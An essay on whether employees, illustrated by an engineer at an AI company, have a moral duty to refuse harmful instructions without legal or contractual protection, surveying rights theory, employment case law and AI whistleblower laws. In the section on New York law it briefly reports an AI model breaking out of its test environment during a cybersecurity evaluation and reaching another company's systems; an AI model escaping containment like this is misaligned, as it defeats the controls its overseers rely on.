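# Whether employees have a duty to refuse harmful instructions when they have no right to refuse

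## What it means to have a duty to refuse without a right to refuse

Employees sometimes receive instructions that will hurt people outside the firm, in places where neither the law nor the employment contract protects anyone who refuses. Whether these employees still have a moral duty to refuse is a question in the ethics of work. The debate draws on older arguments about when citizens may disobey the law and when soldiers may decline to fight. The question also arises today at companies that build artificial intelligence, where staff may have to decide whether to train a system, release it, or keep quiet about what their own tests found. People who think the duty exists also disagree about whether it rests on the worker's own rights or on the good of everyone the work affects.

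Suppose an engineer at an AI company receives three instructions from her manager over a few months. The first is to start training a stronger model before anyone has tested its containment, meaning the barriers that keep a model from reaching systems it should not reach. The second is to release an existing model that she knows recommends a lethal dose in some conversations about medicines. The third is to leave one bad test result out of a report that outside evaluators will rely on to judge whether the model is safe. Suppose also that she has the facts right, that no law where she works protects a refusal, and that her contract lets the company dismiss her for declining assigned work.

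An instruction is a directive by which an employer intends to oblige an employee to act. A manager who remarks that it would be nice to ship by Friday has not given one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the example of a ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck. The order gives the midshipman a duty he did not have before. The captain has what philosophers of law call a power, an ability to change what other people must do. The engineer's manager is trying to use the same kind of power, but he may fail if the instruction is outside his authority.

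The engineer refuses when she openly says no, whether she then stays in her job or resigns. Stalling or quietly putting the bad result back into the report is not refusal, because her manager still believes that she has complied. Telling a regulator about the missing result is disclosure, a separate act with its own justification and risks. A duty to refuse means that complying would be morally wrong, which is a much stronger claim than that refusing would be admirable.

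### Claims and liberties

The word "right" causes more trouble, because people use it for quite different things. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) pulled them apart, and philosophers still widely accept his scheme. Two of its definitions matter most for the engineer:

- A person has a liberty (Hohfeld preferred "privilege") to do something if and only if she has no duty not to do it.
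- A person has a claim that someone else do something if and only if that other party has a duty to her to do it.

The engineer has a liberty to refuse if she does nothing wrong by saying no. She has a claim against the company if it owes her something, such as not dismissing her for saying no. In the same way, she has a claim to her wages because the company owes them to her.

Hohfeld used the example of a shrimp salad to show that a person can be free to do something without having a right against interference. The salad's owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but they don't promise not to interfere. If he eats it, he wrongs nobody, and if one of the owners holds the dish so tightly that he gets nothing, nobody wrongs him either. Hohfeld also argued that an eminent English judge had confused the two ideas. The judge began with a man's liberty to earn his living in his own way,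 called it a right, and concluded that everybody else had a duty not to prevent him. That duty may well exist, but it needs a separate argument.

A right of refusal, then, is a claim and not merely a liberty: a claim not to suffer punishment or dismissal for refusing. (Hohfeld's full scheme also contains immunities, which exist where another party has no power to change one's position. Some protections against dismissal take that form. A professor whose university cannot fire her for publishing unpopular views has an immunity.)

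### Three ways of having no right

"She has no right to refuse" could mean that the company can legally dismiss her for refusing. It could also mean that nothing in her terms of employment lets her turn down assigned work, or that the company would not morally wrong her by dismissing her for refusing.

An employee can have one kind of right to refuse without having the others. A firm might promise its researchers that they can opt out of military projects even if no statute protects that choice. A dismissal can be lawful and within the contract and still treat someone shabbily. Moral rights rest on moral reasons and legal rights on the laws of a particular society, so statutes and contracts can't settle whether the engineer has a moral claim. Writers on civil disobedience draw similar distinctions. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kimberley Brownlee's *Conscience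 and Conviction* argues separately that civil disobedience can be morally justified, that it is a moral right, and that people who commit it should have a qualified exemption from criminal conviction.

In the example, the engineer has neither the legal protection nor the contractual power. The example doesn't specify whether she has the moral claim, and most of the philosophical difficulty lies in that question.

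### Whether the combination is coherent

A duty to refuse without a right to refuse is a contradiction if "right" means liberty. Suppose the engineer has a duty to refuse to release the faulty model but no liberty to refuse. By Hohfeld's definition, lacking that liberty means having a duty not to refuse, and so a duty to release the model. She would then have a duty to release it and a duty not to release it, and she could not satisfy both. So if she has a duty to refuse, she also has the liberty to do so. Brownlee makes the point in passing in a 2013 *Boston Review* exchange about soldiers: "being required to act entails being permitted to."

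This step holds for duties that remain after all the relevant considerations have been weighed. Before that, duties can conflict. The engineer has a duty to do the job she promised to do and a duty not to help poison strangers, and she has to work out which outweighs the other. (Anyone who believes in real moral dilemmas, where every option is wrong, will reject the step even for final verdicts.) The liberty in question is also moral. She may have a legal duty under her contract to release the model while having a moral duty not to, because contract law and morality can require different things.

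No similar inference takes us from the duty to a claim. The engineer can have a duty to refuse even if the company is permitted to dismiss her, however unpleasant the result, because the duty concerns her conduct and the permission concerns the company's.

Soldiers are a real example. McMahan (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers*, argues that fighting in an unjust war is generally wrong even for soldiers who keep to the rules of combat. A soldier ordered to fight in such a war can either obey and do wrong or disobey and be punished. McMahan wants the law to allow selective conscientious objection, which would let serving soldiers decline a particular war. *Immoral Military Service* suggests the same remedy for volunteers who have no legal right to refuse to kill when they are convinced that their side's cause or conduct is immoral. These proposals presuppose that soldiers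 can have a duty to refuse before the law gives them a right to. If the duty began only once the law permitted refusal, current law would not force anyone to choose between doing wrong and being punished, and there would be much less reason to reform it.

A person can also have a right without a duty. Jeremy Waldron argued for a "right to do wrong", which, according to course notes from Pomona College, is a right against interference that covers wrong acts as well as good ones. Brownlee's example is a doctor who is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses to give blood transfusions. If he has a right to object, the people who assess his case should ask whether he is sincere and stay agnostic about whether he is correct. This is a right of conscience, which lets people decline acts that conflict with their convictions, whether or not those convictions are correct. A duty to refuse harmful instructions,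 by contrast, depends on whether following them would cause harm. If the engineer has misread her data and the model is safe, releasing it would not harm anyone, however sincerely she believes it would.

### Does the duty bring a claim with it?

Logic alone therefore does not attach a claim to the duty, but a moral argument might. Pope John Paul II made one in *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), an encyclical (a papal letter on doctrine) concerned mainly with abortion and euthanasia. He wrote that refusing to take part in an injustice is "not only a moral duty; it is also a basic human right." Without that right, he reasoned, a person would have to perform an action incompatible with human dignity, and this would compromise freedom itself, whose purpose is to be directed towards the true and the good. He concluded that civil law should recognise the right and that objectors need protection from legal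 penalties and from disciplinary, financial and professional harm. He was referring to physicians, other health-care staff and the directors of hospitals and clinics, but his sentence about injustice is general.

On his view, a person can have the duty to refuse without legal protection or any contractual power to decline, though she must have the moral claim. In the same passage, he grants that refusing may require people to sacrifice prestigious positions or reasonable hopes of advancement. A little earlier, he holds up as an example the Hebrew midwives who disobeyed Pharaoh's order to kill newborn boys, and who presumably had little legal protection.

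The argument from dignity directly supports a claim against compulsion, which falls a little short of that conclusion. A company that dismisses the engineer does not force her to release the model. She can refuse and keep her integrity, though she loses her job and income. A claim against losing a salary needs a further premise, and a plausible one is that a bad enough threat amounts to compulsion. An engineer whose residence permit depends on her job is much closer to being forced than a colleague with two other offers. But that premise supports protection by degrees, strongest against ruin and weak against a missed promotion, which is less than the Vatican demands. Partial protection is a respectable position in the literature. William Smith, in a commentary on Brownlee, defends a moral right to civil disobedience that rules out some forms of interference and permits others.

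Brownlee argues more directly that nobody should be penalised for performing a legal and moral duty. She compares refusal with paying taxes, or with voting where voting is compulsory, which states penalise people for failing to do but never for doing. She reads McMahan's proposal as giving soldiers a legal duty to refuse to fight in unjust wars, and infers that a soldier who refuses correctly should face no penalty, even if a penalty would deter malingerers.

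The argument depends largely on the duty being a legal one. A state that fined people for paying their taxes would be punishing what it had itself demanded. The engineer's company demanded compliance, so it is at least consistent in dismissing her for refusing. But a narrower point about punishment seems to apply to her case too. To punish someone is to condemn what she did, and it is unjust to condemn a person for doing her duty. The engineer therefore has a claim against punishment, at least by people in a position to see that she was right, though not obviously against every loss that follows from refusing.

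McMahan drew nearly this distinction in his reply. He argued that not all penalties are punishments, since a parking fine deters without condemning anyone. Some of the burdens he would place on objectors could be seen as compensation to taxpayers. He also accepted that any system for judging objectors will make mistakes. Some people whose reasons were objectively correct will be denied an exemption, and he thought they should be willing to endure the penalty, though the state should strive to avoid "this injustice". By calling it an injustice, McMahan in effect concedes that these objectors have a moral claim against the penalty, even when institutions fail to honour it.

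Waiver looks like the best candidate for a clear case of a duty to refuse with no moral claim at all. Suppose that when the engineer joined the company, she freely agreed that it could dismiss her for any refusal, in return for a salary that reflected the risk. People can ordinarily give up their own claims, as when someone releases a friend from a promise. If she gave up hers, she has no complaint when the company dismisses her for refusing. But the people who would receive the lethal advice agreed to nothing, and she could not waive their claim not to be harmed, so her duty to refuse is as strong as before.

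Someone who agrees with John Paul II could answer that the engineer cannot waive this right, because it is essential and belongs to her as a human being. Philosophers dispute whether such rights are possible. If they are, a duty to refuse injustice always comes with a moral claim. Otherwise, the duty usually comes with a claim against punishment but can remain without one. On either view, the lack of legal and contractual protection does not show that the engineer may comply.

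### Why the ground of the refusal matters

The waiver case depended on the difference between what the company owes the engineer and what she owes other people. A worker can base a refusal on her own rights, such as her right of conscience, or on the rights of particular people, such as the users who would take the wrong dose. She can also base it on the common good, which means roughly the shared conditions, such as safety and just institutions, that members of a community need to live well.

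Accounts of the common good differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* describes it as the facilities and interests that members of a community have a special obligation to care about because of their relationship to one another. Standard examples are courts, clean air and public safety. The common good differs from the greatest total welfare, which can be calculated without considering how people are related to one another. It also differs from what economists call public goods, which nobody can be kept from enjoying and which one person's use does not diminish.

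The encyclopedia's main example is a refusal. During the Watergate scandal, President Nixon ordered his Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, to fire the special prosecutor investigating him, and Richardson resigned instead. Many would say that he had an obligation to refuse, whatever it did to his career, because his office required him to uphold the rule of law. That explanation hardly depends on his own rights. But Richardson held a public office, and it takes further argument to show that an engineer at a private company has similar obligations.

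A duty to refuse for the sake of the common good is also much smaller than a duty to work for it. In *Working for the Common Good*, Thakkar (2022) asks whether citizens have the larger duty, and distinguishes a demanding version, which requires them to serve the common good as well as they can, from a milder one, which requires only a genuine contribution. The engineer could reject both versions and still think that she must not help damage the conditions other people depend on.

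The two grounds can be compatible. The Vatican, quoting an encyclical by John XXIII, holds that guaranteeing personal rights and duties is the best safeguard of the common good. But the two grounds can require different remedies. Suppose the engineer refuses to leave the bad result out of the report, and her manager moves her to another team at the same pay and gives the report to a colleague. If her refusal rested on her right of conscience, the company has fully satisfied her claim, but the evaluators still receive a report with the bad result missing.

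## What the law protects when an employee refuses

An American employer can usually dismiss someone for refusing a legal instruction, even if following it would hurt people outside the firm. The law mostly protects employees who refuse to break a law or to do a task that would endanger their own life. New York and New Jersey protect more kinds of refusal. Several newer laws protect AI workers who report dangers but not those who refuse to contribute to them.

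In many countries, employees have a legal duty to follow lawful and reasonable instructions, and a serious refusal can justify dismissal. *Labour Appeal Court confirms dismissal for unauthorised gathering and insubordination* (2026), a case note by the law firm Fasken, describes a South African example. Staff held an unauthorised meeting in a canteen and stayed for several hours after their employer told them to return to work or leave the premises. The court held that the instruction was lawful and reasonable and that dismissal was an appropriate penalty for the prolonged refusal.

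Under a rule like this, an employee can at least argue before a tribunal that an instruction was unreasonable. Most American employees can't make that argument. Employment in nearly every US state is at will by default, so either side can end the job at any time, with or without a reason, unless a contract or statute provides otherwise. If the company fired the engineer for refusing, it wouldn't need to show that its instruction was reasonable or that refusing was misconduct, and she would need to find an exception to the default to challenge the dismissal.

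### Dr Pierce and the saccharin formula

The Supreme Court of New Jersey's decision in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980) is an important source of one exception. Grace Pierce, a doctor employed at will, directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho. In 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid medicine for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener that some people then suspected of causing cancer.

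The team first agreed that this formula was unsuitable for the United States, although its saccharin concentration matched that of the version sold in Europe. A version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Then, apparently after a directive from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the existing formula. Ortho would continue its laboratory studies and ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people.

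Pierce thought the company had no justification for asking while the safety of saccharin was in dispute. She told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she interpreted it. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. Her salary would have stayed the same, but she regarded the move as a demotion, resigned and sued. Because Ortho wanted judgment without a trial, the court had to view the evidence in her favour, and assumed that the dispute over loperamide was the only reason she had lost her job.

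The court created an exception to employment at will and then held that Pierce fell outside it. Under the new rule, an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to do something that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". The employee has to identify a specific expression of that policy in legislation, administrative rules, judicial decisions or, sometimes, a professional code of ethics. A code that serves only the profession's own interests probably doesn't count.

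Pierce's case was difficult partly because she had claimed only that saccharin was controversial, not that it was harmful. When a lawyer asked whether the formula was unsafe, she answered that she didn't know. Ortho could not test the drug on patients until the FDA approved, so the majority concluded that her continued work could not have hurt anyone. The judges said that the case would be "far different" if the FDA had refused and Ortho had insisted on human tests anyway.

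The majority also found that the oath's general promise never to do harm did not specifically forbid this research, so her refusal rested on her own moral judgement. The court held that personal morals do not entitle an employee to keep her job, and it predicted "chaos" if a single doctor's conscience could determine whether a project continued.

That last argument seems weak to me as an account of what Pierce wanted.

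She sued for damages, and an award would not have stopped the research, because Ortho had already taken her off the project and could continue without her. The court's concern is more persuasive if many employees refuse at once, or if an employee who refuses is hard to replace.

The majority added that it did not mean to restrict an at-will employee's right to refuse work she believes is unethical. In Hohfeld's terms, Pierce had a liberty to refuse but no claim against dismissal.

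Justice Pashman accepted the new rule but dissented because he thought Pierce should have a trial under it. He cited the Declaration of Helsinki, the Nuremberg Code and the American Medical Association's guidelines, all of which restrict experiments on people when a doctor judges the risk unreasonable. The majority replied that Pierce hadn't relied on any of these codes. An AI engineer would have more trouble than Pierce finding a code with comparable standing, because her field has no licensing body like medicine's.

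The FDA's role also makes the case hard to apply to AI. American developers generally don't need a regulator's approval before they release a general-purpose model, so an engineer who goes along with a dangerous release can't count on an agency to stop it. That gives her a stronger moral reason to refuse than Pierce had, but her legal position may be worse because her industry has fewer rules, which leaves her fewer clear mandates to cite.

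Courts elsewhere have differed on which refusals the law protects. The Supreme Court of New Jersey surveyed decisions from other states, including a Colorado case in which a nurse lost after refusing to cut her staff's overtime because she feared for patients. In Alabama, which had declined to adopt a public-policy exception, an employee lost after alleging that her employer had fired her for refusing to falsify medical records. New Jersey later widened its protection with the Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986, which covers an employee who refuses to take part in something she reasonably believes is illegal, or incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety or welfare.

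### Refusing to break the law

Employees who refused to break the law have fared better. California courts allowed claims by a worker who would not give false answers to a legislative committee and by another who would not join a price-fixing scheme. Subdivision (c) of the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) now forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for refusing to participate in an activity that would violate a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal rule or regulation. An employer who violates the section can face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, in addition to other remedies.

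The section protects refusal less than disclosure. An employee who reports information needs only reasonable cause to believe that it discloses a violation. The refusal clause has no such wording, and a California appeal court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that the refused activity must be one that would actually result in a violation. An engineer who reasonably misreads a regulation could therefore be protected for reporting the work to the authorities but not for refusing to do it.

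Complying with an illegal instruction has its own risks, as Banele Mbuyane found at Standard Bank in South Africa. The Labour Court's *Mbuyane v Dekker NO and Others* (2025) recounts that in October 2019 he weighed a delivery of coins and found a bag of 10- and 20-cent pieces short. His supervisor agreed that the bag should go back to the security company, but told him that the bank's system would show the full amount. He went along with the false balance, a surprise inspection exposed it, and the bank dismissed them both.

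Mbuyane argued that disobeying his supervisor would have been insubordination. The arbitrator answered that he had a "positive duty" not to follow an unlawful instruction and could have gone to someone else in the bank. In June 2025 the Labour Court let the decision stand. On this kind of review, a judge can intervene only if no reasonable arbitrator could have reached the result, so the court was not endorsing dismissal as the right penalty. The judge noted that the bank had never accused Mbuyane of fraudulent intent and that another arbitrator could reasonably have thought dismissal too harsh.

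Daily Maverick's *Damned if you do, dismissed if you don't* (2025) criticised the ruling for putting junior employees in "an impossible bind", because they have to work out which instructions are lawful and risk their careers by refusing the others. The criticism does not fit Mbuyane's case very well, since he knew that the balance was false. It is more persuasive where the law is unclear, as it often is with new technology. An employee who misjudges an instruction there is either insubordinate for refusing it or shares the blame for misconduct by following it.

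Mbuyane's case and the canteen case also leave a gap between them. An employee should refuse an unlawful instruction and obey one that is lawful and reasonable. An instruction that is lawful but will injure strangers does not clearly fit either category, so the protection of an employee who refuses it depends on a tribunal finding it unreasonable.

### Danger to the worker and danger to others

American law protects some refusals of legal work when the work could kill or seriously injure the worker herself. A rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, protects an employee who refuses in good faith to expose herself to a dangerous condition and has no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person would have to agree that she faced a real danger of death or serious injury. The danger must also be too urgent to remove through the normal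 enforcement channels, and where possible she must first have asked her employer to fix it.

The US Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Whirlpool had hung a wire-mesh screen beneath the overhead conveyors at an Ohio factory to catch falling parts, and maintenance workers sometimes had to step onto it. One fell through and died. Less than two weeks later, two others refused an order to work on the screen. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put written reprimands in their files. The Court held unanimously that the agency had the authority to protect such workers from discrimination, but noted that the rule doesn't require employers to pay people for work they refuse to do.

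The engineer can't use this rule on behalf of the people who would take a lethal dose, because she isn't exposed to the danger. Even if she fears that an untested model will escape and harm everyone, including her, she would probably struggle to show that her workplace exposed her to an immediate danger of the kind the rule addresses.

She may also be protected if she acts with colleagues. The National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions and collective action, protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court protected workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. The cold affected their own working conditions, which matters because the Court accepted in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), even while reading the Act broadly, that some activity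 is too remote from employees' interests as employees to qualify.

This can exclude concern for other people. In *Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, declined to protect two nursing-home nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because it found they were acting for the residents and not over their own working conditions. Engineers who stop work solely to protect users could be denied protection for the same reason. They would have a better case if they also feared being held legally liable themselves, or being disciplined for taking part.

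The Act does not protect every stoppage that has the right purpose. It excludes supervisors, and it generally does not protect employees who refuse part of their assigned work while staying on the job and accepting pay for the rest, such as an engineer who continues her other projects but won't release one model.

### Laws written for AI companies

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, protects employees who disclose certain information, but the clause that protects them, as reproduced by FindLaw, does not mention refusing work. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who gives the information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's requirements or that its activities pose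 a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects all employees who report violations of its requirements, but it protects reports of a catastrophic risk that involves no violation only when they come from staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI finds it unclear who belongs to that smaller group. The law also protects only people whose employment contracts are governed by California law.

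The threshold for danger is also high. California Labor Code section 1107 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must be doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A model that recommends lethal doses to users one at a time might kill more than 50 people without meeting this definition.

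SB 53 can still indirectly help an employee who refuses. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because these duties come from a state statute, Section 1102.5(c) should protect an employee who refuses to help breach them. Each new safety duty that a legislature imposes on a developer gives its California staff legal protection for refusing more instructions.

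New York gives employees a more direct right to refuse. The important provision is section 740 of the state's general labour law, rather than its RAISE Act on frontier AI, which is due to take effect in January 2027. Section 740 forbids retaliation against an employee who objects to or refuses to participate in an activity that she reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers current and former employees and some independent contractors. An engineer who refuses to release a model that she knows recommends lethal doses seems to have a good claim under it, even if the release is legal. Illinois, which also has a frontier safety law, protects refusal under its general Whistleblower Act when the employee believes in good faith that taking part would break the law.

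New York is unusual in protecting employees who report dangers that are not illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes state law as patchy and notes that most states protect only reports of legal violations. It gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper argues that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

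The federal bill that they favour would close much of that gap for disclosure. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about a violation of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. Someone who wins a case would get reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. But the bill protects providing information and taking part in investigations, and has no clause on refusal.

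An engineer who refuses will normally tell her manager why, and that explanation could be a protected disclosure. The company would then argue that it dismissed her for leaving the work undone and would have dismissed anyone else who did the same. Under the burden of proof that the bill adopts, she would have to show only that her disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company could still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the refusal alone.

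In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to add a refusal clause modelled on the protection that federal employees already have. The clause would protect an employee who refuses a directive that she reasonably believes would require her to violate federal law or an AI-related state law. The reasonable-belief test would improve on California's clause. But the proposal would not protect an employee who refuses to help create a danger that breaks no law, even though it would let her report that danger. Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill does not address retaliation through immigration status, which matters to an engineer whose residence permit depends on her job.

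Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to advance it by unanimous consent in late September. Sayidali and colleagues describe a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June.

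Other federal proposals could change the state duties that make some refusals lawful. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's office said a package she co-wrote would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, summarise a Politico report that by December Trahan was reworking one part of the package, the FRONTIER Act, to override only less stringent state laws. Section 1102.5(c) also covers federal statutes, so Californian employees who refuse would keep about the same protection if the federal duties were equally strict, and less if they were weaker.

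In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety and consumer protection. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report infringements of that Act. The Directive covers an unusually wide group, including employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and the staff of suppliers. Like the American bill, it protects reporting but gives no general right to refuse work. An employee who refuses in Europe may still be better off than one in the United States, because most European countries require employers to have a valid reason for dismissal.

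### The engineer's three instructions

The table applies these laws to the engineer's three instructions, with each row assuming that she works where that law applies. Her original case assumed a workplace with no legal protection for refusal, which rules out New York for at least the second instruction. The entries are interpretations of the legal texts, and a court could disagree with several of them.

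| Law | Start training before containment tests | Release the model that recommends lethal doses | Leave the bad result out of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey's public-policy exception | Covers refusal only if she can identify a clear public policy against it | Same test, with better evidence of harm than Pierce had | Same test; a law against misleading evaluators would help |
| California Section 1102.5(c) | Covers refusal if training would breach a safety framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow | Covers refusal only if release would break a specific statute or rule | Covers refusal if the omission would be an illegal false or misleading statement |
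| New York Section 740 | Covers refusal if she reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific | Probably covers refusal | Covers refusal if she reasonably believes the omission is illegal or creates such a danger |
| OSHA rule | Almost certainly does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| National Labor Relations Act | Covers joint action tied to the staff's own working conditions | Same limit; concern for users alone may not qualify | Same limit; fear of personal liability might supply the tie |
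| California SB 53 | Disclosure only, if the risk is catastrophic or the company breaks SB 53 | Probably not even disclosure | Disclosure only, on the same conditions as for training |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Disclosure only, if the omission breaks federal law or ignores a substantial and specific danger |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Disclosure only, if training breaches EU law in a covered field | Disclosure only; product-safety rules may apply | Disclosure only, if the omission breaches the AI Act or another covered law |

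## How an employer's instruction comes to bind an employee, and where it stops

Where the law would let the company dismiss the engineer for refusing an instruction, her manager may think she also has a duty to obey him, and for most of her work he is right. She agreed to take direction when she joined. She and her colleagues can't build anything together unless they follow a common plan, and her manager sometimes knows things she doesn't. If she has a duty to refuse, it has to override any duty to obey that arises from these facts.

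### Commands and threats

Most employers expect their staff to feel obliged to follow instructions. Owens (2026), in *Authority and Agreement*, contrasts them with a protection racketeer, who makes it unwise for shopkeepers not to pay but doesn't try to convince them that they owe him the money. A boss has what Owens calls de facto authority when employees reliably do as he says because they feel obliged to. Most firms depend on this, since constantly watching reluctant staff and enforcing every instruction would often cost too much. *Legitimate Authority and the Business Corporation* uses a looser test, on which a manager exercises authority if he intends people to comply and they generally do. It also disputes the common premise that companies necessarily run on authority.

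People can feel obliged when they aren't. To test whether the engineer has a real obligation, Owens would set aside all her other reasons to comply, such as the threat of dismissal, the wisdom of the instruction, or everyone else's compliance. If she is still obliged simply because her manager gave the order, he has a power of command over her. Owens argues only that employers sometimes have this power, not that they have all the authority they claim.

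Fear of dismissal therefore isn't a duty to obey. If the engineer would release the faulty model only to keep her job, she is under pressure. Owens thinks that people who give in to pressure can often shift some of the blame onto whoever applied it, so the pressure may partly excuse her for obeying, but it doesn't oblige her to obey.

Ownership doesn't create the obligation to obey either. A host can ask a guest to leave or forbid him to enter a room, but can't order him around like a servant. Similarly, the company can lock the engineer out of its servers, but owning them doesn't give it the power to oblige her to start a training run. The philosopher Christopher McMahon (not the McMahan who writes about soldiers) also separates a manager's control of property from his authority over people. He rejects the "moral unity of management", roughly the view that both have the same moral basis.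 Moriarty (2007) objects to that rejection in *McMahon on Workplace Democracy*. Even if Moriarty is right, this helps the company little here, because owning a thing doesn't include a right to injure people with it.

So the obligation needs another source. McMahon, in *Authority and Democracy* (1994), examines three: a promise to obey, the benefits of cooperation, and expertise.

### What the employee promised

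A builder who promises to paint a house by Friday owes the owner a painted house, but he hasn't agreed to take orders about how to paint it. An employee's promise is more open-ended, because she agrees to do tasks that a manager will name later. Owens argues that she has promised something even if she can resign at any time, since an employer could fairly feel misled by someone who resigned at the first instruction she disliked.

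Owens calls the employee's promise an acceptance of agency. She has to follow instructions within the scope of her job, and in exchange the employer takes over responsibility for what she does in following them. This is an unusually strong defence of obedience, because it implies that an employee who carries out a binding order need not be acting wrongly even if she knows that it is the wrong thing to do. In Owens's example, a boss orders an employee to dismiss someone who may not deserve it. She is responsible for breaking the news tactfully, and the employer is responsible for the dismissal. If every instruction worked like this, the engineer could release the model and the company would be responsible for the deaths.

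Owens doesn't think that every instruction binds an employee. If a boss tells a driver to deliver a package at twice the speed limit, the driver isn't obliged to obey, and he is responsible if he does. Employees also have to work out for themselves whether a decision is the employer's to make, and they are responsible for their mistakes. Responsibility transfers to the employer only if there is an order. If the engineer's manager merely asks her to leave out the bad result, she shares the responsibility with him.

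The driver's case does not settle why the order fails to bind. If the only reason is that speeding is illegal, a lawful instruction that will kill people might still bind. If the reason is that speeding endangers others on the road, the engineer's lack of legal protection makes no difference to whether an instruction binds the engineer.

The principle that promises to do immoral things are invalid, which Owens attributes to McMahon, favours the second explanation. *Promises and Following Orders*, a 2013 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, gives an example in which someone promises to obey Bob, and Bob asks him to murder John. His promise to obey no more obliges him to murder John than a direct promise to commit the murder would.

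Promising to kill John does not seem to give an assassin any reason to do it, even one outweighed by the wrongness of murder. When a promise is outweighed, the person who made it usually still owes something to the person he promised. A man who misses lunch with a friend because he is driving a stranger to hospital owes the friend an explanation. But an assassin who decides not to kill John owes his client no apology for sparing him, though he should probably return the fee. Also, if each promise of this kind added a little reason to kill, an assassin would have more reason to kill John if he made the same promise to more clients.

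The better explanation is that people can't promise away what belongs to others. The engineer could not waive the users' claim not to be harmed, so she could not sign it away by promising to obey. Her contract therefore gives her no reason at all to release the model or mislead the evaluators, although it still obliges her to do the rest of her job. The training run is harder to judge, because a promise to do risky work isn't a promise to do wrong. Whether starting the run is wrong depends on how dangerous it is, and she can't find that out from her contract.

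McMahon concludes, much more broadly, that a contract can't be the basis of a manager's authority. His reasoning seems to be that managers need authority largely to get employees with different moral aims to work together. But an employee who thinks an instruction is immoral will also think that her promise doesn't cover it, so the promise would fail just when the manager needed it. According to *Authority and Autonomy* (1998), a review article on his book, McMahon accepts that promissory authority may work in small organisations, and that voluntarily accepting benefits can take the place of an explicit promise.

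Owens answers that people can make binding promises to do something "immoral", in the sense of the word that matters for settling moral disagreements at work. An example from a review of McMahon's later book *Public Capitalism* makes this plausible. Lego sells a set with princesses, which some of its employees may think reinforces traditional gender roles for girls. An employee who thinks so can still be bound by her promise to help make it. Like many employees, she believes her company is making the world slightly worse, but she doesn't believe it is poisoning anyone. A promise can cover instructions that an employee considers misguided without covering those that would wrong people outside the firm.

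Thomas Christiano also objected that McMahon hadn't ruled out that managerial authority rests on a promise. Nien-hê Hsieh defended McMahon in a 2005 symposium, to which McMahon responded in *Comments On Hsieh, Moriarty and Oosterhout* (2007). Hsieh argued that McMahon could meet the objection by adopting a view about the moral limits of relationships in which one person submits her will to another. But he thought McMahon would then have to give up his liberalism, presumably because liberals tend to let adults decide for themselves which jobs to accept.

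Moriarty drew attention to McMahon's "moralization" of the workplace and its role in his ranking of the three kinds of authority. The worry seems fair for most firms. Employees spend most of the working day following instructions that nobody has a moral view about, such as which bug to fix first, and a promise is enough to bind them to those instructions. But even if Christiano is right that ordinary managerial authority rests on a promise, that promise has the same limit as the promise to Bob.

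### What working together requires

McMahon thinks managers have authority because they make cooperation possible. Lego's employees can make toys that please children only if someone coordinates them, and no plan will be everybody's favourite. Each employee therefore has a reason to follow the manager's plan even if she would have chosen another, and this reason doesn't depend on anything she promised.

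The economist Ronald Coase explained why firms use orders instead of a series of bargains. If workers were all independent contractors, they would have to renegotiate whenever a machine broke down or a colleague called in sick. In a firm, a worker moves to another department "because he is ordered to do so."

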